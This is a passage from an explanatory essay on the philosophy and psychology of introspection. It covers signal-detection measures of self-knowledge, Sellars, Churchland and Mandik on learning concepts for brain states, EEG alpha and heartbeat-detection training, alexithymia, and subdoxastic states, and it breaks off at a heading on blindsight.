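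These results are a bigger problem for the claim that everything people consciously see is broadcast from the prefrontal cortex than for the claim that people need broadcast in order to report. Nobody asked the participants during the recording which way a face was turned. If someone had, the information might have reached the prefrontal cortex then. A supporter of the theory could therefore call the direction of the face preconscious, but would then have to accept that someone can look straight at a face without being conscious of which way it is turned.

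Scholars also disagree about whether signal strength and broadcast are separate conditions. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau want researchers to compare stimuli that people can tell apart equally well but experience differently. Otherwise, they argue, an effect of strength may look like an effect of consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, objects that if workspace theory is true, being able to tell stimuli apart is part of what broadcast gives a person. Holding that ability constant would then remove part of what the researcher wanted to study, just as comparing only people with the same energy would in a study of how extraversion affects careers.

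### Lasting long enough, in a usable form

A state that someone has noticed can still be gone before she reports it. In 1960 George Sperling briefly flashed twelve letters in three rows. People could usually name only about four, though they said they had seen them all. But if a tone just after the flash signaled which row to report, they could name most of that row. They didn't know the row beforehand, so most of the letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. When Sperling delayed the tone by about a second, the advantage had faded.

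The philosopher Ned Block takes such results as evidence that people experience more than they can report. Dehaene and colleagues think most of the letters were only preconscious, and that people overestimate how much they see because they can look at any detail they want. Dehaene's group also says science can't currently settle whether someone might have an experience they can't report. On either view, the person could have reported any one row, but memory failed before they could report them all. Short-term memory also limits what people can say when they think aloud.

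The brain also has to hold the information in a usable form. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex carry information about colours and faces, but spread across very many neurons. Dehaene and colleagues propose that people can report a feature only if some small group of neurons responds specifically to it. Damage to a later area called V4 can abolish colour vision in half of the visual field. The first area still carries colour information, but the patient can't see or report colour in that half.

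Other information lies in the strength of the connections between neurons and never becomes neural activity itself. This might be why people can recite the steps of a long division but can't say how "seven sixes" gives "forty-two". Each step of the division is active in turn, whereas the knowledge that links the question to the answer only shapes what becomes active next. The explanation is plausible, but Dehaene and colleagues left finding a clear case of this kind to future research.

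Finally, neurons may hold information in a suitable form but lack the connections needed to report it, as may be the case in the systems that control breathing and posture. Some patients with damaged connections can no longer report words or colours that their brains still process, and the split-brain patient who laughed without knowing why had lost such a connection. These cases are causal evidence that reports need a route to speech, but not that the route has to pass through a global workspace.

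### Measuring access

To compare how well people notice different things, researchers need a measure that separates what someone can detect from how readily she says "yes". The usual one is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, a method that engineers first developed for radar. Suppose an experimenter plays a faint tone on 100 trials and nothing on another 100. A listener says "yes" on 84 of the trials with a tone, which are hits, and on 16 of those without one, which are false alarms. Her sensitivity is

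d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The z of 84% is about 1 and the z of 16% is about −1, so d′ is about 2. A listener who couldn't hear the tone would have as many false alarms as hits, and her d′ would be zero. Someone with a looser response criterion, who says "yes" on weaker evidence, might score 98% hits and 50% false alarms, and her d′ would also be about 2.

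This measures how well she detects tones, not how well she knows her own mind. To get closer to measuring self-knowledge, researchers ask how confident she is in each answer and check whether she is more confident when she is right. This tests metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental performance. The measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that would produce her confidence ratings if she based them on all the information she used to answer.

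The listener is right 84% of the time. Suppose she says she is very confident on 59% of her correct answers. If her confidence used everything that her answers did, she would also be very confident on about 14% of her mistakes. Suppose the real figure is 22%. Ideal confidence would produce that pattern only in someone with a d′ of about 1.6, so her meta-d′ is 1.6. Dividing it by her d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency:

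meta-d′ / d′ = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8

Roughly speaking, her confidence captures 80% of the signal that her answers relied on. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* notes that people often score below 1 and occasionally above it. Scores can exceed 1 because confidence can draw on extra information, for example if a listener realises just after answering that she pressed the wrong key.

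The ratio has known faults, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared it with the alternatives and found none clearly better. A more basic limitation is that being confident in an answer is different from knowing what an experience was like. The two often go together, but *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* describes an experiment in which they did not. We therefore can't infer from a person's efficiency with tones how well she would describe a pain.

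### Damage and stimulation

Experimenters can change the strength of a signal, the time before a mask, the focus of attention, or the delay before a report, and see whether reports change. This gives causal evidence that these factors matter. The evidence for broadcast is mostly correlational, since it consists of brain activity that accompanies reports. In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues still listed the use of magnetic pulses to disrupt the frontal and parietal circuits as a question for further research.

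Researchers have since studied what happens when these areas are damaged or disturbed. Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, cites a 2014 study by Stephen Fleming and colleagues of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. The patients did as well as other people on a visual task, but their metacognitive efficiency was about 50% lower. Morales also cites a 2010 study in which Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues stimulated healthy people's brains. The stimulation altered people's judgments of their own performance, but their performance stayed normal.

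Both studies are evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps people judge how well they have seen something. They are weaker evidence that it broadcasts what people see, since we might then expect extensive damage to make people worse at the visual task too. But the studies don't rule out broadcast, because a patient's remaining tissue could have been enough for it.

### Introspection as signal detection

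Morales bases his version of the scanner theory on signal detection theory. A conscious experience has some intensity, which he calls its "mental strength". When a person attends to the experience, it produces an internal response that is usually stronger for stronger experiences, but varies because of noise. She judges that she is in pain, for example, if the response is strong enough.

Someone with a severe toothache will almost always judge correctly that she is in pain. An hour after taking a painkiller, she may still have a mild ache but sincerely tell the dentist that the pain has gone. On this account, even severe pain could go undetected in rare cases. False alarms are also possible, as when dental patients report pain even though an anaesthetic, or the removal of the nerve, should have made it impossible. Morales suggests that fear and the vibration of the drill either produce a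 strong response or make the patient more willing to call a weak response pain.

This account is attractive partly because it explains introspection's successes and failures in the same way. It also explains why philosophers who think mainly about severe pain tend to trust introspection, while those who think about faint or fleeting experiences tend to doubt it.

But the account is still hard to test. An experimenter can calculate d′ for tones because she knows which trials included one, but for pain she has only the person's report. McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, replies that researchers can identify errors by asking what best explains all the evidence. If a patient reports pain in a tooth that has no nerve, the best explanation may be that the report is mistaken. But fear might instead have caused a real pain, as it might have for Churchland's spy.

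Peripheral vision raises a similar difficulty. Morales suggests that it may produce vivid experiences from poor information. If so, people who say that everything looks sharp are describing their experience correctly and are wrong only about what they can make out. The playing-card demonstration then isn't evidence against their introspection.

Dołęga objects in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* that the account doesn't say what kind of mechanism introspection uses. Introspection looks direct if the important part is the response that the pain produces, but more like inference if the important part is the decision about how strong a response has to be. Morales also doesn't explain how people decide when to be confident. So the model could be right about when people notice their pains and still leave open whether their reports are direct.

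It also covers only states that have a felt intensity. In *Mental strength*, Morales argues that a single kind of intensity applies to all conscious experiences, from pains to mental images. A belief that whales are mammals doesn't seem to have this intensity when nobody is thinking about it, yet people can report it as soon as someone asks.

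## Can learning new concepts bring more states within reach?

Two people can have equally strong sensations, attend to them equally closely and still differ in what they can report, because one has learned concepts that the other lacks. At a wine tasting, a beginner may say only that the wine is red and sharp, while a more experienced taster names the acid and the tannin. Some philosophers think people could extend their knowledge of their own minds in the same way, and psychologists have tried to train people to do it.

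### Jones and his pupils

Wilfrid Sellars argued in the 1950s that people need concepts to be aware of anything, including their own thoughts, and that they get these concepts from a shared language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, this left him needing to explain how a child learns the concept of a thought. A parent can teach her the word "cow" by pointing at cows, but can't point at a thought. She can't get the concept by noticing her own thoughts either, if noticing them already requires the concept.

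Sellars answered with a story about a community whose language covers physical objects and behaviour but has no words for thoughts or sensations. One member, Jones, notices that people often act intelligently without speaking. A man fitting a tap may read some of the instructions aloud, announce what he will do next, and then carry on in silence. Jones suggests that something like speech goes on inside the man and guides what he does. Jones has never observed this inner speech, but he posits it to explain behaviour, much as physicists posited particles too small to see.

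Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, describe how people come to use this theory to report their own thoughts. Jones's pupils first apply it to other people, and then one of them, Dick, applies it to himself by watching his own behaviour. When Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports this and frowns if it doesn't. Eventually Dick gives fairly reliable reports without checking his behaviour. Jones later adds a theory of sensations to explain why Fred sincerely describes pink elephants that nobody else can see, and he trains people to report sensations too.

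Dick's early statements are inferred reports. If his later ones are direct, learning has brought his thoughts within reach of direct report. But Triplett and deVries call this change "rather troublingly mysterious". Jones's applause can link a thought to the words for it only if the thought already affects whatever produces the words. Otherwise Dick can rely only on his behaviour and circumstances, and he may have learned to infer from them so quickly that he no longer notices. Jones also can't correct Dick about thoughts that never show in his behaviour.

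In their chapter, written as a dialogue, Triplett and deVries disagree about whether the story is plausible for pain. Triplett finds it baffling that people could snatch their hands from a fire, feel the pain, and never grasp that the pain made them do it. DeVries replies that the hand starts to move before the pain registers. Triplett accepts this but points out that hunger, for example, builds up slowly and makes people act.

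The story seems more plausible for thoughts than for pains. The five-year-olds who had just worked out where their toothbrushes were, but denied having thought about anything, resemble Jones's neighbours before he taught them. It is hard to imagine the same children failing to notice the pain of a burnt finger.

### The conductor and the wine taster

Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, thought that new concepts could take people much further. His argument starts from trained perception and runs roughly as follows:

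1. A child hears a symphony as one seamless voice. Forty years later, the same person conducts it and hears separate chords supporting a melody.
2. The conductor has the same ears. He has learned a system of musical concepts and practised until he can apply them without working anything out.
3. People also learn most of the distinctions they make among their own mental states. They learn them slowly, and mainly pick up the ones that their language already marks.
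4. With a poorer psychological vocabulary they would notice less in themselves, and with a richer one they would notice more, although their native discriminatory mechanisms would be the same. These are the nervous system's unlearned capacities to respond differently to different internal states.
5. A completed neuroscience would supply a far richer vocabulary. People who had mastered it could introspect their brain states as brain states, including dopamine levels in the limbic system and the firing rates of particular pathways.

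Churchland's other examples include a wine taster who can distinguish fifteen or twenty components in what most people call "red wine", such as ethanol, fructose and tannin, and estimate how much of each is present.

Experiments on trained perception only partly support these examples. Christophe Micheyl and colleagues found in 2006 that classical musicians could hear pitch differences about six times smaller than non-musicians could. But the non-musicians caught up after four to eight hours of practice, without learning any music theory. Practice alone can therefore sharpen an ability that Churchland attributes to concepts.

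Training does not seem to remove the limit on how many smells a person can identify in a mixture. In 1996 Andrew Livermore and David Laing found that even professional perfumers and flavourists could identify only about three or four. Wine tasters can also use sweetness, acidity and roughness on the tongue, but they still seem unlikely to identify fifteen or twenty components.

Trained concepts can also mislead. When Gil Morrot and colleagues gave 54 wine students a white wine dyed red, the students described its smell with the same terms they had used for a real red wine. The colour had largely determined their descriptions, though these may have felt to the students like direct reports of what they smelled.

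The weakest step in Churchland's argument is the one from music to dopamine. Musical concepts help the conductor because his ears already pass on enough information to separate the notes. Churchland says that better concepts let people use distinctions their native mechanisms can already make, but he gives no evidence that these include differences in dopamine levels.

### Reading the instrument itself

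Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, defends Churchland by separating two ways a sensation can be "of" something. First, it carries information about whatever normally has to be present for it to occur. Second, it prompts a judgment, which depends on the concepts the person has learned to apply. Someone may have a sensation that carries information about a distant insect and still not see an insect, because she doesn't interpret the speck that way.

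Churchland compared people to an ammeter, whose needle shows how much current is flowing through a circuit. The needle moves because of a magnetic field inside the instrument, so an engineer could add a second scale that gives the strength of that field. The ammeter would then also measure its own internal state. Mandik's simpler example is a thermometer marked in millimetres of mercury instead of degrees. On this view, a person who learns neuroscience similarly applies new concepts to sensations she already has.

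The main objection is that introspecting an experience may reveal only what the experience represents. Gilbert Harman gave the example of Eloise, who is looking at a tree. He predicted that if she tries to attend to her experience instead, she will find only more features of the tree. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. If it holds without exception, learning neuroscience would not let Eloise introspect her neurons.

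Mandik rejects transparency, which he thinks is like claiming that one could mark a thermometer in degrees but never in millimetres. He says people find it plausible because children learn to call things blue long before they learn that there are sensations of blue, so judging the object becomes an ingrained habit.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks introspecting brain states is impossible in principle. But millimetre marks work because the height of the mercury is visible. No marks would let someone read off the weight of the glass, because the weight doesn't affect the mercury's height. Likewise, a brain state has many properties, and new concepts can help a person report only those that affect their judgment.

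Churchland's standard for introspection is also easy to meet. In Mandik's example, someone who has learned to judge automatically, on seeing steam, that coffee is hot counts as seeing its heat. Likewise, a woman who knows that pins and needles come from nerves short of oxygen can introspect the shortage, provided that when she feels them she judges, without reasoning, that her nerves lack oxygen.

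However, she would report a shortage of oxygen exactly when she would otherwise have reported pins and needles, so she would not be noticing anything new. If the theory were wrong, her report would be wrong too, no matter how carefully she attended to her foot. Her report is a borderline case of a direct report, because the state prompts it but a general theory supplies the part about oxygen.

Pain is a better example for Churchland. A stubbed toe often produces a sharp pain, then a slower, burning ache. Fast nerve fibres, called A-delta fibres, carry the signals for the sharp pain, and slower C-fibres carry those for the ache. Someone who had always called both sensations "pain" could learn to tell them apart and name the fibres. She would then be reporting a real difference between her states, but one she could already feel.

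### Does awareness come before the concept?

Sellars held that people need a concept of a state to be aware of it. In *Introspection Without Judgment*, Giustina argues that this would make most such concepts impossible to acquire. Newborns surely don't have the concepts of elation or the taste of papaya. People seem to acquire these concepts by attending to the experiences. If they could attend to an experience only by applying its concept, they would need the concept before they could acquire it. Giustina concludes that there must be a kind of introspection that doesn't involve classifying anything, which she calls "primitive introspection".

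She imagines a man whose taste buds have never worked. They start working, and somebody blindfolds him and puts a slice of papaya in his mouth. He can't recognise the taste as papaya, as sweet, or even as a taste, but he can certainly attend to it.

A follower of Sellars could reply that the man merely responds to the papaya and becomes aware of the taste only once he can classify it. People might also acquire concepts just by having experiences, without attending to them. Giustina argues against this with the example of an aspiring sommelier, who has to concentrate on each wine. Otherwise, anyone who drank enough wine would become an expert.

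Something in the man has to respond to the taste of papaya before he can learn to name it, whether or not that first response counts as awareness, so this question matters less for reports. Giustina concludes from this that training should help people who get their experiences wrong because they misapply concepts, just as it can help someone with good eyesight who misidentifies birds, but that mistakes caused by faulty primitive introspection will be much harder to correct.

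### Why pain and colour are easy

Some concepts take far less learning than a sommelier's. Aydede and Güzeldere (2005), in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, explain this using the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information. Every signal carries a most specific piece of information, which they call digital, and everything that follows from it, which they call analog. A colour photograph of a box carries very specific information about the box's size, shade, position and lighting. This contains the less specific information that the box is a cube and has six faces.

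To classify something as a cube, a person has to pick out its shape and discard the rest. Aydede and Güzeldere call the amount of detail lost the "abstraction distance" between a concept and the experience behind it. The distance is short for colours because there is hardly any detail to discard. A tomato's colour depends on how its skin reflects light of many wavelengths, but the visual system represents the result as a single shade, without any sign of its complicated cause.

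Aydede and Güzeldere compare a colour sensation to the sound of a buzzer connected to a camera. The buzzer sounds only when the scene exactly matches a particular photograph, so the buzz carries all the information in the photograph, but nobody could extract the details by listening to it. They conclude that people don't learn the concept of red by putting together simpler features. Having the sensation is enough to trigger the concept in anyone with a suitable mind. Some detail is still lost, because people can tell apart shades side by side that they could not recognise a day later.

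When someone applies the concept of red to a tomato, her judgment carries information about both the tomato and the brain state it caused. Usually only the tomato matters to her. With pain, the experience itself matters because it hurts, and it carries little information about the damage that caused it. On this account, the ordinary concept of pain is therefore about an experience from the start, which is why young children can report pain before they have any theory of the mind.

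To report an *experience* of red, the child has to apply her colour concept to her own state instead of the tomato. Aydede and Güzeldere think she also needs concepts such as seeing and believing, which children learn from other people and begin to master between the ages of three and four. If they are right, only some reports require Jones's method of teaching.

Their account also conflicts with Churchland's suggestion that people might learn to recognise a pink sensation as a "chord" of three firing rates, such as 95, 80 and 80 hertz, the way a musician recognises the notes in a chord. A musician's ears give him separate information about the notes. But if a colour sensation is like the buzz, attending to it will never reveal the three rates. A person could still give the right numbers by memorising which rates go with which colour, as a printer learns which inks make pink, but she would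 be recalling the rates rather than finding them in her experience.

It is uncertain which sensations are this simple. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish to most people, so colour experience seems to have some structure that they can notice. The main evidence of what people can extract from a sensation is what they report, so to find out whether training can help them extract more, experimenters need a state that they can measure without relying on those reports.

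### Learning to recognise alpha

The alpha rhythm is one such state. It is a regular electrical oscillation of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, usually strongest when people relax with their eyes closed. Electrodes on the scalp can record it as part of an electroencephalogram (EEG). Most people have no everyday concept of it, so they have to learn to report it.

In the late 1950s Joe Kamiya rang a bell at intervals, asked people whether they were in state A (alpha) or state B (not alpha), and told them whether they were right. He did what Jones did for Dick, but with a machine that could identify the state even without outward signs. Researchers can train language models in a similar way, since they can record a model's internal states directly. After several hours, some of Kamiya's participants reportedly got every answer right. He recalled in *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning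 of the EEG* that this work led to neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain rhythms.

Later results were much weaker. *Self-Prompted Discrimination and Operant Control of EEG Alpha* (Frederick, Heim and Dunn, 2019) describes an earlier replication by Frederick in which 106 participants had to say whether their alpha was high or low whenever a computer prompted them. Even the 40 best performers averaged just under 57% correct by their tenth session, when guessing would give 50%. In a 2016 study, average accuracy never rose above 55% in seven sessions.

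Some participants in that study spent seven sessions learning to raise and lower their alpha before they tried to recognise it. Those who learned to control it then did far better, averaging 81% correct. Learning control may have taught them what alpha felt like. But critics had argued in the 1970s and 1980s that people in such experiments report only their own efforts. Someone who has been trying to relax can guess that her alpha is high without noticing anything else about her state.

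Frederick and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019. A computer prompted participants to produce high or low alpha, and they pressed a button when they believed they had reached that state. After each correct answer, the target switched to the opposite state. Sessions averaged about 115 trials. Among the 22 people who completed three sessions, accuracy rose from 50.8% in the first to 56.4% in the third.

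Chance was lower than 50% in this task. Alpha changes slowly, so after a correct answer it took about three and a half seconds on average to cross into the opposite half of its range. For the last 13 participants, alpha was in the required state only 44% of the time, so random button presses would have been right that often. By this standard, 19 of these participants' 31 sessions were significantly better than chance, whereas only nine were significantly above 50%.

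The researchers argue that people who sensed only their own effort would have been no more accurate than chance. This doesn't quite follow, because a person could make an effort, wait a few seconds for it to work, and then press. However, people who waited longer were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation. Correct presses were also most common when alpha was very high or very low, as expected if stronger signals are easier to notice. But people were at least as likely to press "low" by mistake when their alpha was extremely high as when it was only slightly high, which is hard to explain if they were sensing its strength.

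Kuroda and Kawanabe (2026), in *Conditional Discrimination of EEG Alpha*, removed several clues that might have helped earlier participants, including differences in how long high-alpha and low-alpha trials took to begin. Their participants watched a bar that rose when their alpha rose on some trials and fell when it rose on others. They had to say which kind of trial it was, and three of the five people whose data the researchers could evaluate succeeded.

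Five people are too few to show how common the ability is. The old explanation may also still apply, since a participant could deliberately relax and see which way the bar moved, which would require her to know only what she was trying to do.

Boris Kotchoubey and colleagues reported similar learning in 2002 with slow cortical potentials, gradual shifts in the brain's electrical activity that last for seconds. Patients with epilepsy learned to produce these shifts and estimated how well they had done on each trial. Their estimates matched the recordings better as training went on. The researchers found that neither muscle tension nor general alertness, which patients might have noticed instead, could account for the match. Patients who controlled the shifts better also judged them better, so their sense of effort could still have helped.

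These experiments are reasonable evidence that some people can learn to report a brain state they previously had no concept for, but much weaker evidence that people perceive the electrical activity itself. Frederick and colleagues told participants beforehand what high and low alpha usually feel like, so a participant may have noticed that her mind was quiet and learned to call this "high alpha". Like the woman with pins and needles, she would have given a familiar feeling a new name. But if feedback taught her which of several vague feelings went with alpha, she learned a distinction she had not made before.

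### Feeling one's heartbeat

Heartbeats are bodily events, not mental states, but sensing them is one of the few kinds of inward attention that researchers can check beat by beat. In a task that Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981, people silently count their heartbeats for periods of up to 45 seconds, without taking their pulse. The usual score for each period is

score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

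On a heartbeat-counting test, someone who counts 40 beats while her heart beats 50 times scores 0.8. But people can do well on this test without feeling their heartbeat. A man whose heart beats 65 times a minute could count seconds instead and score about 0.92. Olivier Desmedt and colleagues found in 2018 that scores fell sharply when they told people to count only the beats they felt.

Training people to count their heartbeats raises the same problem. In a 2015 study by Christopher Ring, Jasper Brener and colleagues, people counted their heartbeats more accurately after getting feedback on them. But the feedback also taught them how fast their hearts usually beat, which could explain the improvement.

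A stricter test plays tones either in time with the heartbeat or slightly late, so knowing one's heart rate doesn't help. Many people at rest can't tell the difference. In 2008 Sahib Khalsa and colleagues gave a test based on heartbeat timing to experienced meditators, many of whom had spent years attending to their bodies. The meditators did no better than other people, although they rated their own performance more highly.

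Strengthening the signal works better. Most people can feel their hearts pounding after a run, and Khalsa's group has produced a similar effect with a drug that speeds up the heart. They gave it to a patient with extensive damage to the insula, a brain area that many researchers consider essential for sensing the body's internal state. He could still feel his heart race until they applied a numbing cream to the skin of his chest. The cream did not stop healthy people from noticing the change, so people apparently have more than one way to feel their hearts. If the heartbeat reaches awareness through bodily cues such as sensations from the skin, relying on those cues is a legitimate way to sense it.

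### Words for feelings

Emotions usually come with bodily sensations, but a racing heart can accompany fear, anger or excitement. People also need concepts that separate these states to report which one they feel. Some people find it unusually hard to report their emotions, a condition that the psychiatrist Peter Sifneos named alexithymia in the early 1970s, from Greek words meaning "no words for feelings".

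The name "alexithymia" suggests a failure at the last link, between concept and words, but the trouble could start earlier. A person may not detect the changes in her body, or she may detect them but not know whether they amount to anger or hunger. Researchers looked for a failure of detection by testing whether people with more alexithymia were less accurate at counting their heartbeats. Early studies found that they were, but when Desmedt and colleagues combined many studies in 2022, they found little or no relationship. Heartbeat counting is a poor measure of how well people detect bodily changes, so these results don't settle whether alexithymia involves a failure of detection.

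Alexithymia is also hard to measure. The most common questionnaire asks people whether they are often confused about which emotion they are feeling. Someone who has never distinguished sadness from tiredness may not feel confused, and so may score as though she understood her feelings well.

Kristen Lindquist and colleagues studied what happens when people lose their concepts. They asked three patients with semantic dementia, a brain disease that destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean, to sort photographs of faces. Healthy people sorted the faces into piles for anger, fear, disgust, sadness and so on, while the patients sorted them into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral. The patients could evidently still see that an angry face was unpleasant but had lost the finer categories. The study tested how people perceive others' emotions, so it only suggests what might happen to reports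 of their own.

Other researchers ask people to rate several emotions many times over days or weeks. If a woman's ratings of anger, sadness and fear always rise and fall together, she may be using all three words to mean that she feels bad. Vedernikova, Kuppens and Erbas found in 2021 that people separated their negative emotions more clearly after learning about emotions. Better concepts may have improved the participants' access to their emotions, or the participants may only have learned to use the words more carefully.

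Learning a concept may instead give someone a new state without improving her access to the ones she already had. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain uses emotion concepts to construct emotions from bodily sensations and the surrounding situation. On her view, someone who learns the concept of *Schadenfreude* may start to have an emotion she did not have before.

### The dispute over imageless thought

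Early psychologists gave their observers much more training than most people in these experiments get. From 1901, Oswald Külpe's colleagues in Würzburg asked observers to do small tasks, such as judging which of two weights was heavier, and then describe what had gone through their minds. The observers often reported thoughts with no images or sensations in them. Edward Titchener's observers at Cornell attended to similar thoughts and found faint images or slight feelings of muscular tension.

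Each side thought the other's observers were mistaken. Titchener held that the Würzburg observers had described what they were thinking *about* instead of the experience of thinking. His opponents could answer that people who expect to find an image will eventually find one, whether or not it was part of the thought. Külpe and Titchener had both worked in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, so they partly shared a tradition of introspection.

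Christopher Monson and Russell Hurlburt reexamined the original reports in 1993 and argued that the observers had disagreed less than their professors. Observers in both places described vague experiences that they struggled to put into words. One side called these imageless thoughts, and the other treated them as faint sensations. If this is right, the observers noticed much the same thing and the dispute was mostly about how to classify it. Participants in Descriptive Experience Sampling, such as Abigail, still report thoughts without words or images.

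More training of the same kind could not have ended the dispute. Jones frowned at Dick when Dick's behaviour contradicted his report, and Kamiya corrected people according to the EEG, but Titchener and Külpe had no independent record of whether an observer had experienced an image. They could teach observers to use a concept consistently, but could not check whether the observers were using it correctly.

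### What a concept can't supply

A man born without one of the three types of colour receptor can learn every colour word. He will often use the words correctly, because he can rely on brightness and on knowing the usual colours of things like grass and tomatoes. But if two cards differ only in a way that the missing receptors would have detected, he can't tell them apart by looking, and learning more words won't help.

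Likewise, concepts of mental states probably can't create a signal where there is none. Before a person could learn to report the dopamine level in her limbic system, that level would have to affect her judgment in a way she could distinguish from everything else that alters her mood. Concepts can help her sort signals that already reach her and know what to attend to, as when someone learns to separate a sharp pain from the ache that follows. They can also give her a new name for an old feeling, which is useful but doesn't bring another state within reach.

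## Are some mental states permanently out of reach?

Better concepts won't help a woman report her dopamine level if that level makes no recognisable difference to her judgments. It doesn't follow that nobody could ever report it, since an engineer might one day add the missing connection. Someone who calls a mental state inaccessible could mean any of four things:

1. No possible mind could report such a state directly.
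2. Human minds can't report it, because of how the brain is wired.
3. Its owner could report it, but a motive keeps her from becoming aware of it.
4. Its owner hasn't noticed it yet.

Only the first two imply permanence. A motive can weaken, and a person may notice in a minute what she is missing now.

It is hard to find a state that no possible mind could report. If noticing a state always takes a further state, a finite mind always has at least one state it hasn't noticed, because noticing them all would mean noticing each act of noticing, without end. But this doesn't make any particular state unreportable, because the mind could have used one more state to notice it. A chess player can't reflect on her total absorption in the game without losing some of it, but she can report it a second later.

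The other three kinds of inaccessibility have more plausible examples:

| State | What keeps its owner from reporting it |
|---|---|
| The brain's measure of how the two eyes' images differ | Wiring |
| The timing cues that separate "b" from "p" | Wiring |
| Stored knowledge of grammar | Wiring |
| A wish that horrifies its owner | A motive, if Freud was right |
| Hearing the hum of a computer fan | She hasn't noticed it |
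| What a patient with blindsight detects | Disputed |

### States that feed beliefs

Mental states that occur between sensory input and belief are the best candidates for states that the brain's wiring makes permanently inaccessible to self-report. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called them subdoxastic. They help cause a person's beliefs but are not beliefs.

Any native speaker of English can tell that "a big red ball" is fine and "a red big ball" is odd. Her judgment presumably depends on stored information about English, but if someone asks how she made it, she can say only that the second phrase sounds wrong. If a linguist taught her a rule about the order of adjectives, she would know something about English speakers in general, but she would not have found the rule by looking into her own mind.

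Stich's second example comes from Bela Julesz, who showed each eye a pattern of random black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When he moved a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have measured the sideways shift, called binocular disparity, but people were aware only of the depth.

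According to Stich, subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can't become aware of them, and they are largely isolated from the rest of a person's reasoning. Suppose a woman believes that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and suppose her language system stores that rule. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she probably would if she read the rule in a textbook. The stored rule can affect her judgments about sentences but very little else.

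Isolation of this kind would explain why she can't report the rule, since she can't classify or describe information that reaches only her judgments about sentences. But a state could in principle be cut off from most inferences and still be accessible, as long as it can lead to a judgment about itself. A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that the rule is true but not to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. She could report the rule, however strange her reasoning.

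A third example is less clear. Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't say what was different. Stich accepts that some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. He thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings out a belief she already had. Either way, the men could have found out about the pupils by looking again, but people looking at Julesz's dots can't tell, however closely they attend, how far apart the matching dots fall on their two retinas.

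Vision gives an even clearer example. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond mainly to one eye, yet people are usually very bad at saying which eye an image came from. In 2008 Li Zhaoping showed one item to one eye and its neighbours to the other. The odd item attracted people's attention even when they couldn't tell that it was different. A few people do better than chance at naming the eye under some conditions, though they may be relying on other cues.

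People can learn to report more about phonemes than they usually do. In English, "b" and "p" at the start of a word differ mainly in how soon the vocal cords begin to vibrate after the lips open. Listeners tend to hear "b" if the delay is under about 25 milliseconds and "p" if it is longer, but they aren't aware of timing anything. In 1977, Arlene Carney and colleagues trained people to hear differences between versions of the same consonant that untrained listeners usually miss. The training gave these people access to finer detail in what they heard, but they still couldn't say how their hearing had measured the delay.

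### Do these states count as mental?

If every mental state must be open to introspection, then a measurement of disparity is not a mental state, so it can't be an example of one that is out of reach. Von Eckhardt writes that most British and American philosophers held this view until well into the nineteenth century, including Locke, Hume and William James. Leibniz, Kant and Schopenhauer thought that parts of the mind were hidden, and most philosophers now agree with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early vision and phoneme detection are generally thought to be mental in some important sense, although introspection can't reach them.

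John Searle defended a modern version of the older view. He argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious, and that all other unconscious activity in the brain is just nerve cells at work. On his view, no mental state is permanently inaccessible, but only because of how he defines "mental". Even if the brain's response to disparity doesn't count as mental, it still carries information and shapes what a person believes without appearing in her reports.

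Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way from the stimulation of the retina, and that people must in some sense believe whatever they infer from. Retinal stimulation would then count as a belief. Stich replies that if such processes resemble inference, we should conclude that inference can involve states other than beliefs. In his view, a state represents something to the extent that it resembles a belief about it, for example in its causes or effects. Whether a state is mental may then be a matter of degree, but that doesn't change the question of whether its owner can report it.

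### Thoughts that a motive hides

In 1895 Sigmund Freud described a patient, Elisabeth von R., who had pains in her legs. He concluded that she was in love with her sister's husband and that, at her sister's deathbed, she had briefly thought that he was now free to marry her. He believed she had pushed this thought out of consciousness because it horrified her, a process he called repression. When he told her his conclusion, she protested that it wasn't true.

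If a woman denies having had a thought, a follower of Freud can treat her protest as a sign of repression, but she would also protest if she had never had the thought. In 1990, David Holmes reviewed sixty years of experiments and concluded that none had demonstrated repression under controlled conditions. Later experiments found that people who deliberately avoid thinking of a word sometimes remember it less well, but that is very different from unknowingly hiding a love affair from oneself.

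Even if Freud was right, repression doesn't make a thought permanently inaccessible. Stich has doubts about psychoanalysis, but he points out that, on its account, a mechanism interferes with the normal route from belief to awareness. Without the interference, the person could report the belief, and Freud's treatment depended on this. Stich thinks we might be willing to call a state a belief if we had evidence that something was blocking access to it, but would be much more reluctant if the state was inaccessible by nature.

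### Blindsight

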